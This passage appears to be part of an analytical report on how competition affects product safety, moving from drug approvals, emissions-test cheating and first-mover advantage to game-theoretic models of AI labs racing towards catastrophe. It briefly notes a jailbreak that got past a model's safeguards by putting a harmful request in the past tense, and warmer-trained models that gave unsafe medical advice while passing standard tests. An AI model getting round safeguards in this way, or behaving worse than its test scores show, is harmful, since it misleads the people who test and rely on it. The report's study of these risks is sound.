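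Drugs approved in these rushes later had more reported hospitalisations, life-threatening reactions and deaths. They were no more novel than other drugs, and companies had not timed their applications to reach a decision in December. Cohen and colleagues estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year. This is a rough calculation based on reports from doctors, manufacturers and patients, and popular drugs get more reports because more people take them. It also leaves out the patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

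Faster development does not always make products less safe. In 2012 the FDA started a programme for drugs that show early signs of being much better than existing treatments. Senior regulators advise the companies throughout development. ITIF's *Streamlining Drug Approvals Without Compromising Safety* (2025), a briefing from a Washington think tank, summarises a study of the programme in the Review of Economics and Statistics. Late-stage development took 23 percent less time, and the drugs were as safe after approval as similar drugs that went through the ordinary process. Inexperienced companies saved the most time in the final stage. This suggests that companies saved much of the time by avoiding badly planned trials, and that the effect of speed on safety depends on what a company leaves out to go faster.

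Carpenter called the FDA's deadlines "stand-ins for pressure" to approve, according to CTV News' *FDA deadlines may impact drug safety*. Deadline pressure only partly resembles the pressure of a race to launch a new technology. An FDA reviewer checks trials the company has already finished, whereas a company in a race can shorten the trials. Reviewers know the date in advance and can plan for it, while a company may not know how close its rival is. Missing a deadline may lose the agency money and hurt its reputation, but no competitor takes over its market. A race could therefore produce more haste than a deadline. But a company pays for recalls and lawsuits when its product is defective, which gives it a reason for caution that a regulator mostly lacks.

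### Garages that pass dirty cars

Competition can also reduce safety when there is no deadline and no prize for finishing first. In New York State, private garages test cars' emissions for a fee set by the state, about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere. Garages can't compete on price, so they have to attract drivers in other ways, and most drivers want their cars to pass. Drivers whose cars fail are 11 percent less likely to return the next year, and when they leave, the garage also loses their repair business, which is worth far more than the fee.

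*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages from 2007 to 2010. Each additional competitor within 0.2 miles, or about two city blocks, raised the share of cars that passed by about 0.07 percentage points. Since only 7 percent of cars fail, this means that one more car passed for every 100 that should have failed. The first nearby competitor had about three times the average effect.

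Cars in areas with many garages might be in better condition, so Bennett and colleagues adjusted for make, model, age, mileage and neighbourhood. They also looked at garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as those run by police departments and utilities. These garages have no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when competitors were nearby.

The strongest evidence of cheating comes from a stricter rule for newer cars. A mechanic can erase a car's fault codes shortly before a test, but this also resets several internal monitors, which aren't ready again until the car has been driven for a while. The test allows two unready monitors in cars from model year 2000 or earlier but only one in newer cars, so erasing the codes works better on older cars. Having competitors nearby raised garages' pass rates for older cars but had little or no effect on those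 for newer cars. If the increase came from better repairs, pass rates should have risen for newer cars too.

New garages responded to nearby competitors more strongly than established ones did. About three quarters of new garages closed within two years, so they badly needed customers. But new garages with no competitors nearby were stricter than established ones. This result suggests that competition may affect the standards of new entrants most, and new entrants are common in young industries.

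Nobody retested the cars, so the evidence of cheating is indirect. A garage is also an imperfect model for a company launching something new, because it repeats a routine test thousands of times and gains nothing by being the first in town to test a car. Garages cheat to please their customers rather than to save time, and they usually know what they are hiding, while a developer that skips tests may not know what the tests would have found.

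### Recalls and emissions on the road

Recall counts are an unreliable way to compare product safety because they depend on both how often products are defective and how readily companies admit it. Competition could affect both. A company that repairs a fault quietly, as McDonnell Douglas did with the DC-10's cargo door, adds nothing to the count, while a cautious competitor that recalls a product early looks worse. If a study finds fewer recalls in competitive markets, the reason could be better products or more concealment.

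Measuring a product's performance independently avoids this problem. Kellogg Insight's *What Volkswagen's Emissions Scandal Can Teach Us about Why Companies Cheat* describes research that used emissions measured on the road, where software designed to recognise a laboratory test could not hide them. The researchers measured competition by each manufacturer's market share and by the number of similar cars a buyer could choose instead. Manufacturers cheated more where competition was fiercer. This result comes from statistical models that also account for price, the car's characteristics and the strictness of the standard. It is weaker evidence of cause than New York's model-year rule, because crowded parts of the car market may differ from the rest in ways the models don't include. Still, it extends the finding from small garages to large manufacturers.

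### Who can see the danger, and who suffers from it?

New York's drivers got what they wanted from lenient garages, but the people who breathed the exhaust had no say in which garages drivers used. Bennett and colleagues describe something similar with bond ratings, which rose when a third rating agency entered the market. The companies that issue bonds pay for the ratings and prefer high ones, while the investors who rely on the ratings don't choose the agency.

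Patients, by contrast, suffer from bad care themselves. English hospitals have competed under two sets of rules, with opposite results. In the 1990s they competed on price as well as quality for contracts from local health authorities. The authorities could see waiting times, but hospital death rates were not public until 1999. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2008) found that hospitals with more competitors shortened their waiting times but had higher death rates among heart attack patients.

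In 2006 the government tried hospital competition again. Patients could now choose between hospitals, the state fixed the prices, and more information about quality was public. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) compared hospitals with many and few nearby competitors, before and after the change. Death rates fell more where patients had more choice, and costs did not rise.

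These studies don't isolate the effect of visible quality, because the price rules changed too. A hospital that can't offer a lower price has to attract patients in another way. But fixed prices alone don't ensure good quality, since New York's garages had them and competed by cheating. Heart attack patients also usually go wherever the ambulance takes them, so their death rate is better evidence of how well a hospital is run than of what patients chose. The most likely explanation is that hospitals improved what their customers could judge, and that in the 1990s this was mainly waiting times.

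Competitors may rush even when others can judge the quality of their work, if most of the reward goes to whoever finishes first. The Protein Data Bank publishes quality scores for its structures, so other scientists can tell a good structure from a poor one. Teams still rushed, because a better structure finished second earns less credit.

Together, the studies suggest that competition raises safety when the people at risk choose the product, can judge the danger beforehand, and don't mind waiting for a better version. It lowers safety when the harm falls on others or stays hidden until after the purchase, and a large reward for being first makes this worse. The direction of these effects is better established than their size. The effect at any one garage was small, the drug estimates are disputed, and none of the studies could measure how competition changes the risk of a rare disaster.

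New technologies often meet the conditions under which competition lowers safety. A company choosing an AI model can quickly compare price and speed, but it can't easily tell how much the model would help someone break into other people's computers, and it wouldn't suffer most of the damage if that happened. Publishing test results would help with risks to the buyer, as publishing death rates may have done for hospitals. It would help less with risks to everyone else unless buyers cared about those risks or the law made someone pay for the harm.

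## Why do firms usually release rather than wait?

A firm that could make its product safer by waiting has to compare what the delay would cost it with what it would save. Suppose three more months of tests would cost the firm $30 million in profit and cut the chance of a serious defect from 5 percent to 1 percent. The defect would do $1 billion of harm, of which the firm would pay $200 million and other people would bear the rest.

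Cutting the chance by four percentage points prevents $40 million of expected harm, which is more than the $30 million the delay costs. But the firm's own expected bill falls by only $8 million, so it releases. It would wait only if it bore at least 75 percent of the harm, because 75 percent of $40 million is $30 million. In general, a firm that cares only about profit waits when

share of the harm it pays × reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm ≥ profit lost by waiting.

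The firm in this example knows the exact odds and makes no mistake. Most pressures to release early either raise the profit the firm would lose by waiting or lower the share of the harm it expects to bear.

### What an early firm hopes to keep

Waiting costs a firm little if its customers will buy the product three months later anyway, but a lot if it expects to lose them for good. *First-Mover Advantages* (1988), by the business scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery, describes three ways an early firm might keep its lead. The firm can stay ahead in technology, because its costs fall with experience and it can patent what it learns. It can take scarce assets, such as the best sites or raw materials, before anyone else wants them. And its customers may find it costly to switch once they have trained staff and bought software to go with the product. Airlines create switching costs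 deliberately with frequent-flyer programmes.

Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects, which make a product more valuable to each user as more people use it. People find it hard to leave a messaging service that all their friends use, even for a better one.

These advantages are not guaranteed. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (2012), a later handbook chapter by the same two scholars, cites research from 1981 in which imitators could copy a patented innovation for about 65 percent of what it had cost the pioneer, and copied 60 percent of such innovations within four years. A study of 45 office products and household durables found that network effects also shortened pioneers' survival on average, although they helped large pioneers and those with radically new products. CBS's colour television system failed largely because existing black-and-white sets could not receive it,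 while RCA's compatible system succeeded.

### What happened to the pioneers

Older research seemed to show that firms benefited from being first to market. In the business database that most studies used, pioneers had an average market share of 29 percent, and almost half led their markets. But firms classified themselves, and 52 percent claimed to be pioneers. The database also left out firms that had gone out of business.

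Golder and Tellis (1993), in *Pioneer Advantage*, avoided these problems by using articles and books written when each market was new. They identified the first company to sell in each of 36 product categories and compared it with the "early leader", the company with the largest share when sales began to grow quickly.

| | First to sell | Early leader |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
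| Led the market at the time of the study | 11% | 53% |

The early leaders entered an average of 13 years after the pioneers, though the average gap was five years in categories that began after the Second World War. Chux sold disposable diapers 11 years before Pampers, and MITS sold personal computers before Apple did.

The table makes latecomers look better than they are. Golder and Tellis picked the pioneers by date but the early leaders by success, so the 8 percent leaves out followers that never became leaders. The pioneers' results are more informative, though they depend on how one defines the categories. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines, while Lieberman and Montgomery think it pioneered a separate market for plain-paper copiers. A brand also counts as a failure if its owner stopped selling under that name, even if the owner had made good money first.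 The surviving pioneers had an average market share of 19 percent, still well below the older estimate.

Research on profits is more mixed. Lieberman and Montgomery describe a 2003 study in which pioneers earned more than followers for the first 12 to 14 years and less after that. That early advantage lasts long enough to tempt a manager who expects to leave in five years. Pioneers seem to do worst where the technology is improving quickly. *Deconstructing the Pioneer's Advantage* found that they had lower market shares and failed more often in categories where later entrants could build on much better technology. Lieberman concludes in UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip on Entrepreneurs* that "on balance, first-movers don't do well."

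These studies compare firms that entered years apart, so they can't prove that a three-month delay is harmless. The average time before a rival entered a new market also fell from almost 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between 1967 and 1986, so three months is now a larger part of any lead. Still, if the eventual leader often enters five years late, a three-month delay for testing would probably change who leads in only a few markets.

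### Why the belief survives the evidence

Failed pioneers are easy to forget, and successful followers get a reputation for having been first. Many people think Apple invented the personal computer, and Golder and Tellis note that Apple's advertising built on that belief.

Hurrying can also make sense when the odds are poor. Golder and Tellis suggest that the reward for dominating a market may be large enough to justify a small chance of winning it. If dominating the market were worth $10 billion, a delay that lowered the firm's chance by only 0.3 percentage points would cost it an expected $30 million, the full cost of waiting in the example. No manager can estimate a chance that precisely, so someone arguing for an immediate launch can always say that the delay might lose the market, and statistics from past markets such as diapers can't prove otherwise.

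A manager who doubts that the first firm to market will win still has to deal with investors and competitors who believe it. According to Lieberman and Montgomery, companies and venture capitalists raced to be first during the dot-com boom of the 1990s without much thought about what would protect their lead. If investors expect the first firm to win, they give it more money, which improves its chances. Competitors who expect the same thing hurry, which gives other firms a reason to hurry too.

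### Investors, staff and launch dates

A firm that has signed large contracts has to pay for them whether or not its product is on sale. Anthropic, which filed in October 2026 to go public, has roughly $800 billion in computing commitments and $131 billion in hand, according to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026). It had positive cash flow in the first half of the year, so a short delay would not ruin it. But its third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, and it can hardly meet those commitments without growing a great deal.

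Investors compare companies with their rivals, so a rival's launch can put pressure on a company to release even when it has plenty of cash. Three unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say* (2026) said in September that Anthropic was considering a new model to counter the momentum of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had recently called for the whole industry to slow down. The story shows how a competitor's success and a share sale can both push a company towards release, although considering a launch is not the same as rushing one. Companies may also race to reach investors first. Analysts mentioned in Washington Examiner's *AI giant Anthropic files to go public* thought that listing before OpenAI could be decisive, because investors might not want two such large offerings at once.

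Anthropic has some protection from shareholder pressure. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says that the law requires it to balance shareholders' financial interests against those of the people it affects and its stated public benefit. The founders will control 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake will choose most of the board. But shareholders can still sell. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) said that the company's public-benefit status might lead some investors to value the stock less, which would make it more expensive to raise money. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, urges investors to test whether the authority to pause a release would survive a missed revenue target, though no document can show this in advance.

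The prospectus discloses one real delay. Anthropic put off training a new model for more than a month to strengthen its defences against theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026). A thief might have used a stolen model to hurt other people, but Anthropic would also have lost its most valuable property. Firms accept a delay more easily when they get much of the benefit themselves.

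Recruitment probably adds to the pressure to release, though the evidence for this is weaker. Specialists often want to work on the leading product, and those paid partly in shares lose money when a launch is delayed. If they leave for a competitor, they take what they know with them. But Golder and Tellis also mention a theory that latecomers can hire better workers than the pioneer did, so waiting doesn't necessarily hurt recruitment.

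Launch dates can hurry people even when there is no rival, as the rush of drug approvals each December suggests. Once a company has booked advertising and promised deliveries, a postponement is expensive and somebody is held responsible for it. The benefit is much harder to see. In the example, three more months of tests would change the outcome in only four cases out of 100. In 95 there is no defect, and in one the tests miss the defect. A manager who insists on waiting will therefore seem to have wasted $30 million 96 times out of 100, while one who skips the tests will usually see nothing go wrong and may conclude that they were unnecessary.

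### Harm that other people pay for, or that comes late

The firm in the example ignores $800 million of possible harm because it would fall on other people. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, give the example of people using AI systems to make sexual images of someone without consent. The developer's accounts don't include the harm to the victims, and a prospectus has a similar gap. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, complains that the filing has little about the risks to people other than investors, and proposes a second prospectus for the public.

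Experts see the same mismatch across the AI industry. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts on 24 risks. They considered users and the public the most exposed, and developers and governments the most responsible for addressing the risks. They ranked competitive races among the most severe risks, with a 16.6 percent chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds new safeguards. That figure is an average of opinions, and the study counts a financial loss of $100 billion as a catastrophe, so it should not be read as a forecast of mass deaths.

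Harm that appears late costs a firm less, even if the firm eventually pays for it. At a discount rate of 10 percent a year, a $200 million bill that arrives in ten years is worth about $77 million today. The saving from delay then falls from $8 million to about $3 million. If only half the victims can prove which product hurt them, the saving falls to about $1.5 million. The managers who chose the launch date may also have retired by then. Firms therefore have less reason to test for harm that is slow and hard to trace, even when the total damage is just as large.

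### If a rival will release it anyway

Liability gives a selfish firm a reason to be careful, but even a conscientious firm may release if it expects a rival to do so anyway. On the original figures, a firm that counts every dollar of harm as its own would wait, because it would give up $30 million to prevent $40 million of harm. If a competitor is about to sell an equally risky product to the same customers, and three quarters of the harm would therefore happen regardless, waiting prevents only $10 million of harm, so the firm releases. If it also thinks its own product is safer than the rival's, it may start to see releasing as a duty.

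This reasoning is sometimes correct, but it also suits the firm, and outsiders can rarely check it because they don't know the rival's plans. The rival may be delaying too, or may be hurrying only because it expects the first firm to release. Formal models of races examine when such expectations are self-fulfilling. Mowshowitz finds a version of this argument in Anthropic's prospectus. On his reading, the company will not slow down alone and says it will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to build better AI.

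### What can make waiting pay

Liability directly affects the share of the harm that a firm pays for. In the example, courts would have to raise that share from 20 percent to 75 percent, which would be difficult. A firm with $100 million in assets could never pay more than a tenth of the damage, whatever its legal liability. AI also makes responsibility harder to assign. Bengio and colleagues note that victims may struggle to trace an injury to a particular design choice, and that developers, the businesses that build on their models, and users may all be partly responsible.

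Recalls and damage to the brand cost a firm money even if nobody sues. If the defect would also cost the firm $550 million in repairs and lost sales, its total loss would be $750 million, and the delay would pay for itself. Losses of that size are realistic for a large company, as Samsung and Boeing found out. The incentive to wait is weaker where repairs are cheap. A software company can often send out a correction overnight, which makes it more tempting to sell first and fix later. Brand damage also depends on customers hearing about the defect and having another company to buy from, and a new company with no reputation has less to lose. One firm's accident may also hurt its competitors' reputations, so the firm does not bear all of the reputational damage either.

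Insurance replaces a possible future bill with a premium the firm pays now. An insurer that knew the odds would charge at least $10 million to cover the untested product and $2 million to cover the tested one. The difference is the same $8 million as before, so insurance alone would not persuade this firm to wait. But managers may pay more attention to a certain cost this year than to a small chance of a lawsuit later. If the insurer can't tell a tested product from an untested one, it has to charge the same for both, which gives the firm even less reason to test. Insurance also covers only what the firm would otherwise owe, so it can't make up for weak liability.

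Large buyers have more power than individual customers because they can demand test results before they sign and often have engineers who understand the results. But they use that power mainly to protect themselves, and sometimes they want the product quickly. American Airlines, one of Boeing's biggest customers, pushed it into the hurried redesign of the 737.

### The case for learning from use

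Three months of tests would not always find most of the defects, though the argument so far assumes they would, because nobody can list in advance everything that millions of users will try. Bengio and colleagues describe research in which developers trained language models to sound warmer. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice, yet they scored about as well as before on standard tests. Other researchers got past a model's safeguards by putting a harmful request in the past tense.

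If more testing would cut the chance of a defect only from 5 percent to 4 percent, it would cost $30 million and prevent $10 million of harm, so even a firm that paid for all the harm should release. Delay also withholds the product from people who would benefit from it. Suppose customers would have gained $20 million more from the product in those three months than they paid for it. Then, even on the original figures, the delay costs $50 million in total and prevents only $40 million of harm. But if a rival picks up the lost sales, part of the firm's $30 million loss is not a loss to society, which strengthens the case for waiting. Finally, some firm has to release first, because followers learn from the pioneer's mistakes and can't do so if every firm waits.

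Releasing a product early to learn from its users makes sense for a spreadsheet. Users notice its faults quickly and can complain or stop using it, and the company can fix it before the faults do much harm. The argument fails when the harm is irreversible. Boeing corrected its software too late to help the passengers on the two aircraft that had already crashed. A company that publishes an AI model for anyone to download can't take back the copies, even if it discovers a dangerous ability the next day.

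Learning from use also fails when the harm falls on people who did not choose the product. Elaine Herzberg did not benefit from Uber's experiment in Tempe and had no chance to decline it. Bystanders are also poor sources of information, because they may not know which product hurt them and have no account through which to report it. Learning from use therefore works worst for harm that is slow, hard to trace or suffered by outsiders. Firms also have the least financial reason to prevent this kind of harm.

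## When do models and experiments say competitors will hold back?

Two firms may rush only because each expects the other to. Game theorists have studied when such expectations sustain each other and when a firm would do better to slow down. In the oldest models, from around 1980, firms race for a patent and each decides how much to spend on research. In later versions, a firm can also respond to its rival's progress. Unlike those models, *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes the possibility that research causes a disaster that ruins all the competitors.

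### Cutting safety to finish first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents an early model of a race that can end in disaster. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a skill level, drawn at random between 0 and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is also its chance of avoiding a disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 causes one 30 percent of the time.

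Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team that loses to a successful rival gets 1 minus its hostility towards that rival. A team with a hostility of 0 doesn't care who wins, while one with a hostility of 1 dislikes a rival's success as much as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's skill and the leader is 0.3 ahead. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.7, the other team can overtake it by choosing anything below 0.4. With hostility at 1, losing is worth nothing to the weaker team, so it will accept a success rate of just under 40 percent. The leader has to cut its safety to 0.3, the gap in skill divided by the hostility, so that the other team has nothing to gain by overtaking. The leader still wins, but with a 70 percent chance of disaster. If hostility were 0.5, the leader could keep its safety at 0.6.

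The model's formulas give these chances of disaster when hostility is 1 and the maximum skill is 2, so that skill can matter twice as much as safety:

| What each team knows | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's skill, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own skill | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's skill | 42% | 67% |

Halving the hostility lowers the figures for two teams to 0, 19 and 23 percent. Adding teams usually raises the risk, partly because the leader is more likely to have a close rival. But it can lower the risk when teams know only their own skill and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams gamble and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. With a maximum skill of 5 and hostility at 0.5, the risk falls from 3 percent with two teams to 1.3 percent with five.

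Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that, in their model, the race is always safest when teams know nothing about anyone's skill, including their own. All teams then choose the same moderate level of safety. A team that learns it is weak has a reason to gamble, and a leader that learns it has a close rival must cut safety to stay ahead. But if skill matters little and hostility is low, it can be safer for teams to know everyone's skill than for each to know only its own.

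All this assumes that a disaster is equally bad for every team and that each team knows exactly how much danger it adds by cutting safety. The second assumption probably makes the race look safer than it would be, because a team that underestimates the danger will cut more safety to improve its score and so is more likely to win.

### Five conditions that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that would make companies willing to hold back if they expect others to do the same. Four of these factors correspond to profits in the example of the two firms with a driver-assistance system.

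| Factor | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | A firm thinks its rival is likely to hold back | The probability that the rival tests |
| Shared upside | Both do well if both hold back | $50 million each |
| Low exposure | A firm loses little by holding back alone | $20 million for the firm that tests alone |
| Low advantage | A firm gains little by rushing alone | $65 million for the firm that releases first |
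| Shared downside | Both do badly if both rush | $35 million each |

With these profits, trust doesn't help, because releasing now pays better whatever the rival does. But if customers punish a firm for releasing while its rival is still testing, and this costs the firm $20 million, releasing first brings in only $45 million. A firm then does better to test if it is more than 75 percent sure that its rival will test too. If a firm that tests alone also earns $30 million instead of $20 million, it needs to be only more than 50 percent sure. Changing the profits in these ways reduces how much trust firms need. It may also create trust, since each firm can see that the other has less to gain from rushing.

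Askell and colleagues expect cooperation to be hardest when the leading companies are close together, because a small cut in safety can then change who is ahead. They think companies can build trust by being open about their plans, but that visible distrust also spreads. Rivals are more likely to cooperate when they face the same choice many times rather than once, because they can reward restraint and retaliate against haste.

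In the analysis, holding back is a yes-or-no choice that both firms can recognise. Askell and colleagues concede that a company may neglect safety unintentionally, and that rivals may be unable to tell whether it has broken an agreement. The shared downside also includes only the firms' own losses, so doubling the injuries to bystanders would not make either firm more cautious.

### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

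Fudenberg and Koh, economists at MIT and Columbia, model how two firms that care only about profit react to each other over time. Their paper appeared in September 2026, the same month Anthropic's chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. They examine when the firms would choose pacing, which means slowing their gains in capability so that safety can keep up.

Each firm chooses a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (full speed) and can change it at any time. A year at full speed adds one unit of capability. The safety threshold, the level of capability that safety research and institutions can handle, rises at a fixed rate g between 0 and 1. A disaster can happen at any moment, but only while the more capable firm is above the threshold, and it would permanently end both firms' profits. The hazard is the rate at which such disasters happen, so a hazard of 0.10 a year means roughly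 a 10 percent chance of disaster each year.

A firm's profit grows with its own capability at a rate α and shrinks with its rival's at a smaller rate β. Suppose α is 0.5, β is 0.3 and g is 0.5, and the firms discount future profits at 25 percent a year. Suppose also that the hazard stays constant however far capability exceeds safety, and that both firms start at the threshold.

If both race, each firm's profit grows at 50 percent a year from its own progress and shrinks at 30 percent from its rival's, a net growth rate of 20 percent. If both pace, they move at half speed along the threshold, their profits grow at 10 percent, and there is no danger. In multiples of a firm's current annual profit, the two plans are worth:

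racing together = 1 / (0.25 + hazard − 0.20)

pacing together = 1 / (0.25 − 0.10) = 6.7

Without any hazard, racing is worth 20 times current profit. That falls to 10 times at a hazard of 0.05, 6.7 times at 0.10 and 4 times at 0.20. Pacing is worth the same as racing at a hazard of 0.10. In general, pacing together is worth at least as much as racing together when the hazard is at least (1 − g)(α − β), the extra profit growth from racing, which here is 0.10 a year. This threshold does not depend on the discount rate as long as the hazard is constant.

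This calculation compares two plans that the firms would follow together, so it doesn't fully establish whether either plan is an equilibrium, where neither firm can gain by changing its own plan alone. Fudenberg and Koh find that the equilibria depend on two cutoffs. The lower cutoff is the same (1 − g)(α − β), and the upper is (1 − g)α, which is 0.25 in this example.

| Hazard per year | What the firms do in equilibrium |
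|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | Race |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | Either race or pace |
| Above 0.25 | Pace |

Below 0.10, a firm that races forever earns at least as much as it would if both firms raced, whatever its rival does. That is more than it would earn by pacing, so an agreement to pace would not last.

Between the cutoffs, both firms would earn more if both paced, but neither can bring that about alone. If one slows from a tie while the other keeps racing, it gives up profit without reducing the danger, which depends on whichever firm is ahead. The outcome therefore depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Even a promise that no court would enforce might help, since each firm wants to pace if it believes the other will. The firms can also back the promise with a threat to race forever if either one speeds up. The threat is believable because racing is the best response to a rival that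 races.

Racing stops being an equilibrium when the hazard exceeds 0.25. By slowing to the speed at which safety advances, a firm with a small lead can keep the danger at zero until its rival catches up. It gives up half a unit of capability a year, which is worth 25 percentage points of profit growth. The full α applies because the rival's progress reduces the firm's profit whether or not the firm slows. When the hazard exceeds this loss in profit growth, the firm does better by slowing even if its rival never does.

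Faster progress in safety makes restraint easier. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8, the cutoffs fall to 0.04 and 0.10, because pacing then sacrifices less speed. Patience also makes restraint easier when the hazard grows as capability gets further ahead of safety, because the worst dangers of a race come later.

If capability is already above the threshold, firms that hold back must pause and live with the danger until safety catches up. At a hazard of 0.15, the paper's formulas imply that tied firms would pause only if the wait were shorter than about 15 months, because racing on is worth more to them than a longer pause. Firms that consider restraint late may therefore reject it even though they would have accepted it earlier.

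### When firms can hide their progress

AI companies often have stronger systems in-house than the ones they sell. Fudenberg and Koh include this in their model by assuming that a firm deploys its progress after a fixed delay, and that a rival can't see the progress until then. A firm that secretly speeds up can then build a lead before its rival responds, which becomes more tempting as the delay gets longer.

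In the example, with a hazard of 0.11 a year, the firms can sustain pacing only if the delay is about five months or less. At 0.12 the limit is about 11 months, and at 0.15 it is a little over two years. Above 0.25 the delay makes no difference, because the danger alone is enough to deter racing. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that companies could shorten the delay by letting an outside evaluator, such as the research group METR, work inside them and report on their progress.

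The model assumes that a system creates danger only after deployment. That is doubtful for AI, since a company may use a powerful system for its own research long before selling it. If hidden systems are dangerous, these figures understate the harm from secrecy.

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), published two months earlier by the same two economists, reaches a similar conclusion about visibility in a model where a firm that stops can never start again. A firm is more willing to stop if it knows that its rival will see it stop and can follow. When firms get only very unreliable news of each other, there are equilibria in which neither ever stops and disaster is certain. The outcome also depends on trust, meaning each firm's belief that its rival is rational. With little trust, every equilibrium ends in disaster. With a moderate amount, the firms may either stop at once or race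 to disaster. With a great deal, two rational firms are very unlikely to race forever.

### Why information hurts in one model and helps in another

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose their safety level once and cannot respond to what the others do. A team that learns about a rival's skill learns only how much risk it must take to win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms keep making decisions, so they can also use news about a rival's progress to see whether it is keeping to a safe pace. Each firm knows the other will notice if it speeds up, which makes speeding up less profitable.

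The two results are compatible. Information about who is ahead can encourage firms to gamble when they cannot respond to each other's choices, but when they can respond, information about rivals' conduct supports restraint. Armstrong and colleagues themselves warn that secrecy could make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

A single disclosure often shows both how close a competitor is and whether it has sped up, as when a company publishes a test score that can be compared with its earlier ones. Disclosure is more likely to encourage restraint if it comes quickly, covers work inside the company and includes safety measures as well as capability. It is more likely to discourage restraint when companies expect one release to decide who wins the market, because they would have no later chance to respond.

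### Disasters that spare the firm, and dangers it misjudges

Fudenberg and Koh's firms hold back only because a disaster would end their own profits. If half of all disasters injured outsiders but left both firms in business, the firms would ignore half the hazard. Pacing would begin to pay only at a total hazard of 0.20 a year instead of 0.10, and racing would remain an equilibrium up to 0.50. If no disaster affected the firms' profits, they would race at any level of danger. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing becomes easier if firms care about losses to society, but their main results do not rely on that assumption.

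For most products, an accident hurts the firm responsible more than its rivals, which may even gain customers. The 737 MAX crashes, for example, did far more damage to Boeing than to Airbus. The assumption that an accident ruins every firm fits nuclear power better, because one plant's accident can turn the public against all the others. It could also fit an AI catastrophe that killed a large part of the population or led governments to shut down the industry, but not a steady stream of smaller harms, such as fraud or faulty medical advice, which each company can blame on its own users or a competitor.

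Firms must also judge the danger correctly. In the example, if the true hazard is 0.15, racing is worth 5 times current profit and pacing 6.7. A firm that believes the hazard is 0.05 values racing at 10 and races whatever its rival does. One such firm is enough to start a race, because when the two are tied, the rival can't reduce the danger by slowing alone, and it earns more by racing too, even if it knows the hazard is 0.15.

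Nobody can measure the hazard of a new technology to within a few percentage points, and firms have a financial reason to prefer low estimates. Even a company that has the relevant facts may not use them, as happened when Boeing redesigned MCAS. The models, however, treat a firm as a single person who knows everything anyone in it knows.

### How far might a race exceed the best speed?

Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, tries to quantify the excess in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. The model covers the period between an AI that can automate machine learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three companies divide their computing power among serving customers, safety research and research into stronger models. A catastrophe at any of them would ruin all three, but arriving early improves a company's chance of winning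 a commercial prize.

When the companies race, they get through this period in 18 months, with a 75 percent chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint profits, they would take 69 months, and the chance would be 6 percent. A racing company accepts another month of delay only if that month reduces the danger by 33 times as much as the common rule would require. This gap exists because each company counts only a third of the danger that its own speed creates, and because it hopes to take the prize from the others.

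If only one company slowed to the speed set by the common rule, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75 to 57 percent, which is about 27 percent of the reduction the rule would achieve if it bound everyone. But if all the companies published their discoveries immediately, none could get ahead and all would slow to that speed. Publishing reveals much more than how fast a company is moving, because it gives rivals the results themselves. Gan cautions that real companies would publish late and keep some research private, and that foreign competitors could use what they did publish.

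These figures describe a scenario, not a forecast. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from the AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, and then set the strength of commercial competition so that the companies would race at that speed. Only the comparison with the common rule is a result of the model. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is instead 25 percent, the common rule reduces it to 3.8 percent, and the gap shrinks from 33-fold to about sevenfold.

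If the chance of a catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, the model can't reproduce the assumed race, however strong the contest is. In surveys of AI researchers, median estimates of the general chance of a catastrophe are 5 to 10 percent. Gan reasonably argues that the chance should be higher at full speed, but a reader who accepts the researchers' estimates has little reason to rely on the 69 months. The best speed in this model is also best only for the companies, because it leaves out the benefits to customers of getting better AI sooner and the losses that a catastrophe would impose on everyone else.

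### Pledges that carry a penalty

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models firms racing to finish first and win a large prize. Each firm can develop safely or take risks to go 1.5 times as fast. The model assumes that a disaster harms only the firm that took the risk. Firms tend to copy whichever strategies have earned the most, rather than calculate the best plan.

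If the chance of disaster is above about 78 percent, safe firms do best and safe behavior spreads on its own. Below about 33 percent, risk-taking spreads, and firms earn more on average than they would if all were safe, because the extra speed makes up for the occasional disaster. Between these figures, firms would earn more if all were safe, but risk-taking still spreads.

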